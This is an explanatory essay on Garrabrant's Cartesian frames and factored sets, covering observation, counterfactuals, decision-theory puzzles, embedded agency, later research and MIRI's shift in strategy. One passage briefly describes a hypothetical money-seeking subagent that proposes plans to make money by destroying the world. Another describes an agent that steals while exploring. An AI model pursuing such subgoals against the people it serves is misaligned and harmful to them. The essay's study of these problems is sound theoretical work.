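Garrabrant gives continuous time as a major reason for wanting an infinite theory. In a causal graph, each node is a noisy function of its parents, but in continuous time no moment comes immediately before another, so it is unclear what a node's parents would be. Factored sets don't need parents, because "before" works like ancestry, and we can always zoom in by using finer partitions. Garrabrant also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2012 observation that physics looks like a continuous version of Pearl's diagrams, and hopes infinite factored sets will be a useful new way to look at physics.

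A commenter on Appel's post noted that countably many factors already allow something like continuous time. For example, we can assign a factor to every fraction between 0 and 1, and let the state at time t consist of all factors up to t. Then between any two states there is a third whose history lies strictly between theirs.

This describes a series of separate random shocks, but a particle that moves continuously is harder to model. We can construct Brownian motion, the standard model of a randomly moving particle, from countably many independent random numbers. In Paul Lévy's construction, one number determines where the particle is after one second. A second number is combined with the first to determine where it was after half a second, and further numbers fill in the rest of the path. If we take these numbers as factors, Mayer's theorem applies, but the position after one second comes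 strictly before the position after half a second, because the order follows the steps of the construction rather than time.

We could instead describe the particle by how its state at one time affects its state at the next. In a Markov process, the past affects the future only through the present state. Mayer thinks the theory very probably still works if time moves in steps, with the transition probabilities for each step taking the place of independent factors. In continuous time, we can't adjust these probabilities separately. The transition probabilities from noon to one o'clock are determined by those from noon to half past twelve and from half past twelve to one. If we change only the probabilities from noon to one, the state at half past twelve no longer screens off the earlier state from the later one, so the process is no longer Markov. Mayer considers it unclear how to extend the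 theory to continuous-time Markov processes.

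## Transparent boxes, a coin flip and a forecast: agents inside the world they act on

Garrabrant told Filan that he hopes to use factored sets, mostly without probabilities, wherever people now draw a graph of an agent and its surroundings. Inferring time from data is not the main use he plans. His motivation comes from agents like Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. A theory of such agents has to explain what it means for one part of a world to observe another, what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and how an agent can act on a forecast of its own action's result.

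### Assuming that it will rain

In a finite factored set (S, B), let the partition A represent an agent's options, the set E a fact, and the partition W everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant defines "A observes E with respect to W" by two conditions:

1. A is orthogonal to the question of whether E holds.
2. Given that E does not hold, A is orthogonal to W.

The first condition means that the agent's choice can't affect whether E holds. The second means that if E is false, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. An agent that meets both conditions loses nothing by deciding as if E were true. The agent "observes" E only in this sense, and E may be false.

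Suppose a woman decides whether to carry an umbrella and cares only about staying dry. The factors are her choice and the weather. Her choice doesn't affect the weather, and in sunshine she stays dry either way, so she observes rain even if she hasn't looked outside. This is an odd use of "observes", but it leads to a sound decision, because she can plan for rain and be no worse off in sunshine. If she also minds carrying an umbrella in the sun, W has to record whether she carries it. Her choice then matters in sunshine too, so she no longer observes rain.

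To describe a woman who looks out of the window, we need to define observation for partitions. A partition A observes a partition X = {x₁, …, xₙ} with respect to W if A is orthogonal to X and we can split A into partitions A₁, …, Aₙ, which together determine A, such that each Aᵢ is orthogonal to W given that xᵢ does not hold. Each Aᵢ is in effect a subagent responsible for xᵢ.

Let the factors be the weather, what she does if it rains, and what she does if the sun shines. W records the weather and whether she carries the umbrella. Given sunshine, the history of W contains only her plan for sun, so her plan for rain is orthogonal to W. Given rain, her plan for sun is orthogonal to W in the same way, so she observes the weather. If she had only a single choice between carrying and leaving the umbrella, she would not observe the weather, because one of the two subagents would have to make the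 whole choice, and that choice affects W in both rain and sun. These results match those for the umbrella frames.

They depend on W leaving out what she would have done in the other weather. If W also recorded her unused plan, that plan would always change W, and she would observe nothing about the weather.

### A coin that landed tails

In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent has to decide whether to pay.

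We can model this with two factors, the coin and the agent's choice of whether to pay when asked. W is the payoff:

| Coin | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| tails | pay | −$100 |
| tails | refuse | $0 |
| heads | pay | $10,000 |
| heads | refuse | $0 |

The choice doesn't affect the coin, so the first condition for observing tails holds. But given heads, the choice determines whether the payoff is $10,000 or nothing, so the choice and the payoff have the same history and the second condition fails. The agent therefore does not observe tails. If the predictor never paid after heads, the last two payoffs would both be $0, and the agent would observe tails.

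An agent that can't safely assume tails has to consider both results of the toss. With a fair coin, paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should pay, because it should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. The definition of observation doesn't determine what the agent should do, since it includes neither probabilities nor utilities.

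Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game that doesn't need a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, while Bob's own losses give him a reason to state p honestly. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents either way. Before the draw, her expected loss is therefore 50 cents if she shows low cards and 25 cents if she hides them.

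If the factors are the card and Alice's policy for low cards, the policy makes a difference of 75 cents when the card is high. So although Alice is looking at her card, she does not observe that it is low.

Someone who would refuse to pay the predictor can object that the coin has landed tails and that money in the heads world no longer matters. We can represent this view by merging both heads outcomes into a single part of W. W is then constant given heads, so the agent observes tails. The disagreement about paying becomes a clearer disagreement about what belongs in W, though the definition gives neither side a new argument.

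### A box that is visibly full

Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem violates the other condition. An agent faces two transparent boxes, a small one containing $1,000 and a large one. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take only that box. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty. The agent sees that the large box is full, so taking both boxes seems to be worth an extra $1,000.

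Let one factor be what the agent does on seeing the large box full, and the other what it does on seeing it empty. If the predictor is never wrong, the four elements are:

| If full, take | If empty, take | Large box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | full | $1,000,000 |
| large box only | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | large box only | empty | $0 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |

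Let A be the choice in the first column, since this is the decision the agent faces. The same factor determines whether the large box is full, so A is not orthogonal to the box's contents and the first condition fails. The second condition holds because, if the box is empty, the agent would have taken both boxes, so A can't vary. If a coin toss had decided whether the box was full, both conditions would hold, and the agent could safely take both boxes.

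We can let the predictor make mistakes by adding a third factor for whether it errs. The contents of the large box then depend on this factor and on A, so the first condition still fails however often the predictor errs, even if it is right exactly half the time. In that case the agent's choice has no effect on the probability of a full box, and the agent could safely take both boxes. The condition fails anyway because orthogonality excludes any dependence on a shared factor, even one whose effects cancel out.

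Garrabrant suggests that agents might treat orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision makes no difference in worlds where the coin landed tails, even if this is only approximately true. That would be reasonable for most coins, but it would lose the agent money in counterfactual mugging. To tell the cases apart, the agent would need to know how much it could lose by making the assumption, and the definition doesn't provide a way to measure that.

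### Eight places to draw the boundary

A Cartesian frame over W is nearly the same thing as a factored set with two factors and a function to W. Garrabrant describes such a factored set as a frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. An agent with only one option has no corresponding factor, because a factor must have at least two parts.

With more factors, one factored set can represent several frames. In the party vote example, the factors are Jack's, Kate's and Luke's votes, which give eight elements. Counting only Jack's vote as the agent gives Jack's frame, and counting both Jack's and Kate's votes gives the team's frame. The three factors can be divided between agent and environment in eight ways, including the two that leave one side empty. Jack is a multiplicative subagent of the team because his factor is one of the team's two.

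Additive subagents, which have fewer options, correspond to conditions instead of factors. When Jack and Kate promise to vote alike, we condition on their votes matching. As with the matching coins, each vote then has both factors in its history, and the two voters no longer choose separately.

Garrabrant gave Filan a more general definition, in which C is a subagent of D if D screens C off from the world W, meaning that C is orthogonal to W given D. He pictured a team whose members discuss things internally but affect the world only through the team's official output. Once we know the output, we learn nothing more about the world from what a member said in the discussion.

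This definition is symmetric in C and W, unlike the one for frames, and Garrabrant thinks something may have been lost. The chain rain → wet ground → slippery ground illustrates the loss. Wet ground screens rain off from slipperiness, so rain is a subagent of wet ground with respect to slipperiness, and slipperiness is a subagent of wet ground with respect to rain. Garrabrant would rather not have to decide which partitions count as agents, but he said factored sets had left him somewhat more confused about how to define an agent.

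### Changing one bit by hand

We can also use the chimera function, which combines the factor values of two elements, to answer "what if" questions. Suppose the factors are the first and second bits and the actual element is 00. To find what would have happened if the first bit had been 1, we take the first bit from any element where it is 1 and the second bit from 00, which gives 10.

What would have happened if the XOR of the bits had been 1? We could change the first bit and get 10, or change the second and get 01. The question doesn't specify which bit to change.

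Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if it contains exactly as much information as all the factors in its history combined. The first bit is counterfactable because its history contains only itself, and the same is true of the second bit. The XOR is not, because its history contains both bits, which together distinguish four cases, while the XOR distinguishes only two. If we chose the first bit and the XOR as factors instead, the XOR would be counterfactable and the second bit would not.

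Few partitions meet this standard. A set with n factors has 2ⁿ counterfactable partitions, one for each subset of the factors. A set factored into five bits therefore has 32 counterfactable partitions, out of roughly 10²⁶ partitions in total.

Often the ambiguity doesn't matter. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs, and lights if the switches are in different positions and the bulb works. Both switches are down. If they had been in different positions, would the lamp have been lit? The answer depends only on whether the bulb works, whichever switch we imagine moving. If we also want to know whether the upstairs switch would have been up, it matters which one we move.

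A partition X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the combined factors in X's history are orthogonal to W. X then screens off its own history from W, which represents everything we care about. Whether the switches differ is counterfactable relative to whether the stairs are lit, but not relative to the position of the upstairs switch. For the same reason, the mean of the greenhouse measurements is counterfactable relative to the display but not relative to the gardener's notebook.

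When a question is ambiguous, we have to replace it with a more specific one. In the factored set for rain and wet ground, for example, "the ground is wet" is ambiguous because the factors in its history can combine in several ways to make it true. Garrabrant later used the idea of replacing ambiguous questions to compare two standard decision theories. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what is probable given the act, and causal decision theory judges it by what it would bring about.

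The evidential method picks one of these combinations at random, weighted by its probability given wet ground, so rain becomes more likely. The causal method makes the ground wet directly and leaves the weather unchanged. Both methods replace an ambiguous event with a counterfactable one that uses only factors in the original event's history. When a choice is already counterfactable, the two theories recommend the same act.

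Garrabrant considers both methods wrong as general rules. In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, part of each person's reasoning is shared and part is not. He thinks the right replacement depends on how much of the decision comes from the shared part, which requires looking at how the agent decides. Factored sets let us state precisely what the two theories disagree about, but we need other information to settle the disagreement.

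### Going to the shop because there will be dinner

Agents choose actions because of the results they expect. In the post *Saving Time*, Garrabrant sums this up as "agency is time travel", since an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past. Arrows from the result to the forecast, from the forecast to the act, and from the act to the result form a loop, which causal graphs don't allow.

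He proposes that the forecast is a coarser version of the result. The coarse version can come before the act and the detailed version after it. In a causal graph, the arrow would point the wrong way, from the detailed version to the coarse one, because the coarse version is a function of the detailed one. We could add a second copy of the coarse version earlier in the graph, but then nothing would determine which copy belongs where. In a factored set, two copies of a variable are the same partition, so this problem does not arise.

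Suppose a woman knows whether the shop is open tonight. If it is, she goes by bike or car and comes home with soup or curry. Otherwise she stays at home and has no dinner. The factors are whether the shop is open, which vehicle is available, and which dish is in stock:

| Variable | Values | History |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | dinner, no dinner | shop |
| Act | go by bike, go by car, stay | shop, vehicle |
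| Result | the dish and the vehicle used, or no dinner | shop, vehicle, stock |

The forecast is a function of the result, and each history strictly contains the one above it, so the order is forecast, then act, then result, with no loop.

A coarser description of the result can never be later than the detailed one, but whether it comes before the act depends on which details it leaves out. "Will there be soup?" is also a coarser version of the result, but it does not come before the act because its history contains the stock.

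The model also gives a strange answer if the shop is closed and the woman wonders what would have happened if she had cycled there. The question has a definite answer because the act is counterfactable relative to the result. In the model, she only ever cycles to an open shop, so changing the act also changes the shop. If she had gone, the shop would have been open and she would have got dinner.

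We can fix this by adding her policy as a factor, with the values "go if the shop is open", "always go" and "never go". The set now includes trips to a closed shop. The question "What if I had gone by bike?" becomes ambiguous, but we can replace it with "What if I had been someone who always goes, and had taken the bike?" The answer is a wasted trip. However, an accurate forecast of dinner now depends on her policy, so the policy comes before the forecast. The order still has no loop, but the choice that the forecast was supposed to explain now comes before it. The model doesn't show how she chose her policy by considering its consequences.

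Several commenters on *Saving Time* saw no loop. One cited trading programs, which act on forecasts that are often wrong. A model built from past data causes the trade, and the future price plays no part in it. This is a good objection for ordinary forecasts. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that a noisy forecast would not have the same relation to the result, and a forecast that can be wrong is not a function of the result.

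The proposal is more useful when a prediction is accurate and the agent can see it. Suppose someone tells the woman which vehicle she will use, and she always does the opposite. No possible world contains both an accurate prediction and her response to it. Demski and Garrabrant compare such cases to mapping a road whose builders will look at the map and build the road differently. An accurate prediction that the agent sees must leave out whatever the agent would act to falsify. It must also leave out most of the agent's computation, since a prediction inside that computation can't reproduce every step of it. For these agents, the forecast has to be coarse, so this doesn't need to be assumed.

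A harder example in *Saving Time* involves two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. By Löb's theorem, both find a proof and cooperate. Each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant wants to say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before both programs run. But both programs are deterministic, so there is only one possible run, and a set with one element has no factors. Using factored sets to order the proof and the two runs would require worlds in which the programs behave in logically impossible ways.

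Another commenter suspected that this kind of "time" was only the order in which one solves a set of constraints, and that we would learn little from it about time itself. A year later, the same commenter took the idea more seriously and thought agents perhaps ought to reason in such an order. The dinner example holds on either view, because the histories are the same.

### When the order depends on a coin

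Some loops come from combining cases with different orders. Suppose a coin decides whether Ann or Bob speaks first. The first speaker announces a random bit, and the second announces the XOR of that bit and another random bit. Both announcements have all three factors (the coin and the two random bits) in their histories, so neither is strictly before the other.

We can order the announcements using Garrabrant's conditional time, which compares histories given an event. If Ann speaks first, her announcement has one of the two random bits in its history and Bob's has both, so hers is strictly before his. If Bob speaks first, the order is reversed. A single graph covering both cases would need arrows in both directions.

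Garrabrant also told Filan of a "vague hope" that conditional time might help define agency. For someone planning dinner, the meal comes first and causes the trip to the shop, while in physics the trip comes first. An agent might be something for which such orders disagree. But as the speakers show, a coin can also make two orders disagree, so the definition would need a further condition.

### Emmy's problems, one by one

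Demski and Garrabrant divided the difficulties of embedded agents into decision theory, world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The two formalisms contribute very unevenly to them:

| Problem | What the formalisms contribute |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about acts the agent can prove it won't take | restate it as the choice of a more specific event |
| Copies and predictors of the agent | represent them through shared factors |
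| Updateless choice under logical uncertainty | define updateless observation, but assume a complete list of worlds |
| Models at several levels of description | address it directly |
| Goals stated in terms that turn out not to fit the world | help only if a map between the two descriptions is available |
| A true world missing from the agent's hypotheses | leave it alone |
| Trusting a more intelligent successor, teaching it one's goals and keeping it open to correction | leave it alone |
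| Subsystems with goals of their own | describe the subsystems but not their goals |

The problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills shows how much the formalisms take for granted in decision theory. If the choice of bill is a factor, we can set it to "five" even if the agent is certain to take the ten, so we never divide by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that once we can put different agents into a problem, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work". For an agent that knows its own program, only one choice is logically possible, so the choice is a partition with one part, which can't be a factor.

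Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that occasionally takes a random action to learn what happens. It applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may still hire it if it would steal only through random exploration, but not if it is generally willing to steal. Factored sets explain why the experiment misleads the agent. If the factors are its disposition and whether it explores, "the agent steals" covers both kinds of theft. Whether it gets the job depends on its disposition, so stealing is not counterfactable relative to getting the job. Exploration shows only what happens when an honest agent steals at random, so the agent still has to find out some other way what would follow from a dishonest disposition.

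The formalisms are most successful with models at several levels. Frames have maps between coarse and detailed worlds, and a factored set can contain the coarse and detailed variables together. Garrabrant suggests that Y is a good abstraction of X if Y screens off X from everything the agent cares about. The greenhouse mean passes this test for someone who cares only about the display. But Emmy is too small to store even one complete description of her world, and both formalisms begin with the set of all possible worlds. A modeller outside her world can apply the test, but Emmy would need a way to apply it without listing the worlds.

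Neither formalism represents the goals and beliefs needed to model robust delegation. A frame can represent a successor with more options than its predecessor, but not whether the successor will use them as the predecessor would want. Subsystems raise the same problem. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent that only wants to make money, and the subagent may propose plans that make money by destroying the world. Both formalisms can represent which choices belong to the subagent and how they combine with the rest. They can't represent the subagent's desire for money, so they can't represent the conflict between its goal and the larger agent's.

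## What others have built on the two formalisms since 2020

Most people who have built on frames and factored sets attended Garrabrant's talks, commented on his posts or later wrote papers with him. They checked his proofs, wrote introductions and extended the theory to infinite sets. Few others have proved anything new with either formalism, and nobody appears to have applied one to real data.

### Checking the proofs by machine

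Ramana Kumar translated results about Cartesian frames into higher-order logic so that the theorem prover HOL could check each step. By Garrabrant's talk in May 2021, he had published this work and was doing the same for factored sets.

Kumar ran into a problem because his version of category theory requires the frames over W to form a set, and there are too many frames for that. If they formed a set K, every subset of K could serve as the options of some frame in K, since a frame's options can be anything, including other frames. Different subsets give different frames, so K would have at least as many members as subsets. But by Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members, so K can't exist.

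He asked whether he could restrict the theory to finite frames. The restriction avoids the contradiction because an infinite set has no more finite subsets than members. Garrabrant thought little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite frames himself. Infinite frames might matter if someone added the mixed strategies of game theory, in which a player chooses among options at random. Even a player with two options has infinitely many mixed strategies, one for each probability of choosing the first option.

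The errors that readers reported in the discussions were small. In the umbrella example, the introductory post listed only the four single worlds and the empty set as preventable for the woman who decides both the weather and the umbrella, when she can prevent every set except W. The list therefore implied that she controls four sets instead of fourteen. The missing exception in the multiplicative definitions of observability did affect a theorem, but only for agents with no options.

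Stuart Armstrong compared Cartesian frames with generalised models, a formalism he had already developed. He wrote one post on generalised models as a category and another on how to treat Cartesian frames as a case of them. His work is one of the few attempts to connect frames with another researcher's theory of world-models.

### A menu and two bits

Several people wrote introductions to factored sets. In his newsletter, Rohin Shah uses a menu of six items:

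| | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | chai | Sprite |
| Savoury | lasagna | Caesar salad |
| Dessert | lava cake | strawberry sorbet |

The type of food and its temperature form a factorization. So do the starting letter and the number of words in the name, because each of the letters C, L and S begins one single-word name and one two-word name. But the starting letter and the temperature do not, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and begin with L.

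Shah suggests that the choice between the two factorizations might depend on what we want to know, such as whether an item needs a glass. If only drinks do, the history of this question contains just the type of food in the first factorization, but both the letter and the number of words in the second. The set of six items alone doesn't make either factorization better.

Magdalena Wache's illustrated introduction, from late 2022, also answers readers who doubted that anyone could infer an order from two bits. In her example, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 0.01, 0.09, 0.81 and 0.09. The first bit, X, is independent of Z, the XOR of the two bits, so X is before the second bit, Y. Wache then tries to reach the same conclusion with a causal graph that includes Z and allows hidden common causes.

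Suppose a hidden variable W causes both Y and Z. Once we know W, learning X and Y should tell us nothing more about Z. But X and Y together determine Z, so W must already determine it. Wache concludes that W is the same variable as Z. She treats a hidden common cause of X and Y the same way, which leaves a graph where X causes Y.

The argument proves that W determines Z, but not that Z determines W. More importantly, it doesn't rule out Lee and Spekkens's common-cause model, in which a hidden bit determines X and influences Y, so setting X by hand would not change Y. Garrabrant's conclusion that X is *before* Y still holds, because he treats X and the hidden bit as one variable. Wache's stronger conclusion that X *causes* Y does not follow if "causes" is meant to predict the effect of an intervention. One reader who recommended her post also had doubts about its emphasis on causal rather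 than temporal inference.

The contents page of Garrabrant's sequence lists further introductions, including Filan's two worked examples of conditional orthogonality and a post of toy examples by Thomas Kehrenberg. Shah found the theory hard to grasp. He could follow each step in the proof of the fundamental theorem, but said that "globally it's just a sequence of non-trivial steps to me". Mayer's later proof, which changes the probabilities of one factor at a time, provides some of the intuition he was missing.

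The introductions also brought people into the research. Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam gave Wache feedback on her post, and both became co-authors of the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues.

### Nineteen hopes and four projects

Garrabrant presented factored sets at the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory. In his slides, he rates the subject "about as exciting as Logical Induction" by his own aesthetic standards. A table comparing his theory with Pearl's ends with "Many Many Applications" in both columns. Pearl's theory already had applications, while those for factored sets were listed on a final slide headed "Applications/Future Work/Speculation".

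That slide lists nineteen topics: seven on inference, four on infinite sets and eight on embedded agency. The work on infinite sets has probably advanced furthest, thanks to Appel and Mayer, although continuous time remains a problem. For embedded agency, Garrabrant defined observation and counterfactability. On inference, the 2021 paper proved that the method can work in small examples, but nobody seems to have made progress since then on whether a program can always do it, and do it efficiently.

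In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant described four projects he would like to see. One was to work out the infinite case and look for applications in physics. Another was to write a program that searches for proofs of temporal order. He thought the program should be able to find good examples even if it was useless for inference in practice.

The third was to rewrite the theory in terms of category theory. Filan had complained that the theory had no pictures and that sets of sets of sets became confusing. Garrabrant had already worked out much of a categorical version, but he trusted his taste in category theory less and kept changing the definitions. He also liked having a theory with almost no prerequisites. One idea from that version, merging factors before testing for orthogonality, resembles the approach in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*.

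The remaining project concerns fair coins, which cause accidental independences. Garrabrant suggested adding a group of symmetries to a factored set. For strings of five bits, with one factor for each bit, symmetries that swap any two positions limit the compatible distributions to those in which the bits are independent and all have the same probability of being 1. Adding symmetries that swap 0 and 1 in any single position forces this probability to be 1/2, so fairness is part of the structure instead of a coincidence.

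However, the fundamental theorem no longer holds in its present form. For two bits with these symmetries, only the fair distribution is compatible, and in that distribution the first bit is independent of the XOR. The first bit and the XOR are therefore independent in every compatible distribution, but they aren't orthogonal because their histories still overlap. Garrabrant expected the theorem to fail, at least in its naive version, and didn't know what inference would look like. He thought this was the project he was most likely to take up, because it might help with embedded agency. The 2024 paper instead compared factored spaces with causal graphs.

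### Philosophers, simulators and time

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* is the clearest case of frames reaching another discipline. Garrabrant's co-authors, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, belonged to the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine. They discussed the paper with a research group on formal social epistemology there and thanked the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger for their help. The paper was not an independent adoption of frames, since Garrabrant was an author and MIRI supported the research.

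According to MIRI's *September 2021 Newsletter* (2021), this paper and the one on factored sets came out as preprints. The 2024 paper also came out as a preprint.

A forum post, *Higher Dimension Cartesian Objects and Aligning Tiling*, replaces a frame's matrix with a higher-dimensional array to represent worlds with many agents. It uses these arrays to model recursive self-improvement and tiling, in which an agent builds successors that keep its original properties. It also proposes them as a basis for solving some alignment problems in simulators. The post concedes that these objects lose many properties of frames and are not really extensions of them, so it is uncertain how much of Garrabrant's calculus carries over, especially his theorems about subagents and observation.

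*The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* starts from a reader's difficulty seeing in what sense the 2024 paper contains a theory of time. Garrabrant credits Pearl with such a theory, but the post points out that Pearl's book gives the mathematics without spelling out the metaphysics. The post tries to state that metaphysical view rigorously. A careful reader found this necessary, which suggests that the philosophical part of the theory still needs work, even where the theorems are secure.

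Other researchers have worked on the same problems without these tools. Mooij used bipartite graphs for systems with deterministic relationships, and Wyeth and Hutter studied embeddedness through a variant of AIXI. People outside the original circle are therefore interested in these questions, but few have adopted Garrabrant's answers.

### After the two sequences

Garrabrant's next series of posts, *Geometric Rationality* (2022), was on a different subject. It collects techniques that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, or equivalently the expected logarithm. If a bet is equally likely to leave someone with one coin or four, the ordinary expectation is 2.5 coins and the geometric expectation is 2, the square root of 1 × 4. The techniques include Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets, and Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between parties.

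Garrabrant's forum posts then became rare. As of April 2025, his latest listed post was a question about concave utility from April 2023. He had told Filan's listeners that he tends to have "big chunks of output rarely", and the December 2024 paper fits that description.

MIRI's priorities changed more sharply. In December 2020 its then executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI continued to support agent foundations, a separate line of work, on a smaller scale. In its 2024 Mission and Strategy Update, MIRI announced that public communication and policy change were its new top priority (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). It had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development.

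MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) described this as MIRI eliminating the team. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the process that led to the decision, and in August he still had no funding.

### Clearer concepts or too little to show?

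Rohin Shah made the most specific case that the formalisms clarify concepts. People in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, and Shah wrote of Cartesian frames that "there hasn't been a nice formalization of this until now". He said he also learned from them that an agent can observe a fact only if the environment has full control over it. He judges foundational theories partly by whether he can explain their main results without difficult notation. Frames did very well on this test, except for the general definition of a subagent, which he found too unintuitive to include in his summary.

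Ben Pace, who reviewed the 2020 posts for LessWrong, valued Cartesian frames because they helped him see that he has more agency when he treats a constraint as something he could change. He also found it almost impossible to believe that nobody had thought of factorizations of a set before Garrabrant. Group theorists had in fact already studied them as Cartesian decompositions.

Garrabrant's defence is that abstract work can pay off in unplanned ways. He was trying to understand time and decision theory when he found a possible way to tell good concepts, such as blue, from bad ones, such as grue. He called this the strongest case he could make for factored sets, because people who oversee an AI system need to know which concepts it uses. Filan agreed that such work was needed, complaining that researchers looked for concepts in neural networks with methods that gave good results but had little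 theory behind them. Garrabrant did not claim to have a replacement for those methods, and told Filan that "you're not going to be directly applying the kind of math that I'm doing".

The case against the formalisms is that neither has produced a working algorithm for inference, an empirical result or a method for aligning an AI system. Shah, despite his favourable opinion of frames, made a related point about factored sets in 2021. He recalled that the motivation was to do causal inference with learned features and apply it to embedded agency, then added, "Well, we actually haven't done that yet". Garrabrant himself still pictured a causal graph when working on an example of inference with factored sets. He considered this a bad sign, though not a strong one, because the theory was new.

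MIRI's decision to part with the team is weaker evidence against the mathematics than it may seem. MIRI said it was pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but it could still think the theorems are valuable. A reader on the forum where MIRI (2024) reposted its announcement made the good objection that a pause in AI development is useful because it gives people time to do something, so an organisation that wants a pause should also want research for that time. MIRI could reply that it has limited money and attention, and that the pause has to come first.

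Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the research can take. The record since 2020 is poor if useful AI safety research has to affect systems built in the next few years, but a sound definition and a theorem that others have extended are a reasonable start if there are decades available. Lack of time doesn't explain every gap, though. Garrabrant suggested in 2021 writing a program that searches for short proofs of temporal order, which would need little new theory, but nobody appears to have published one.
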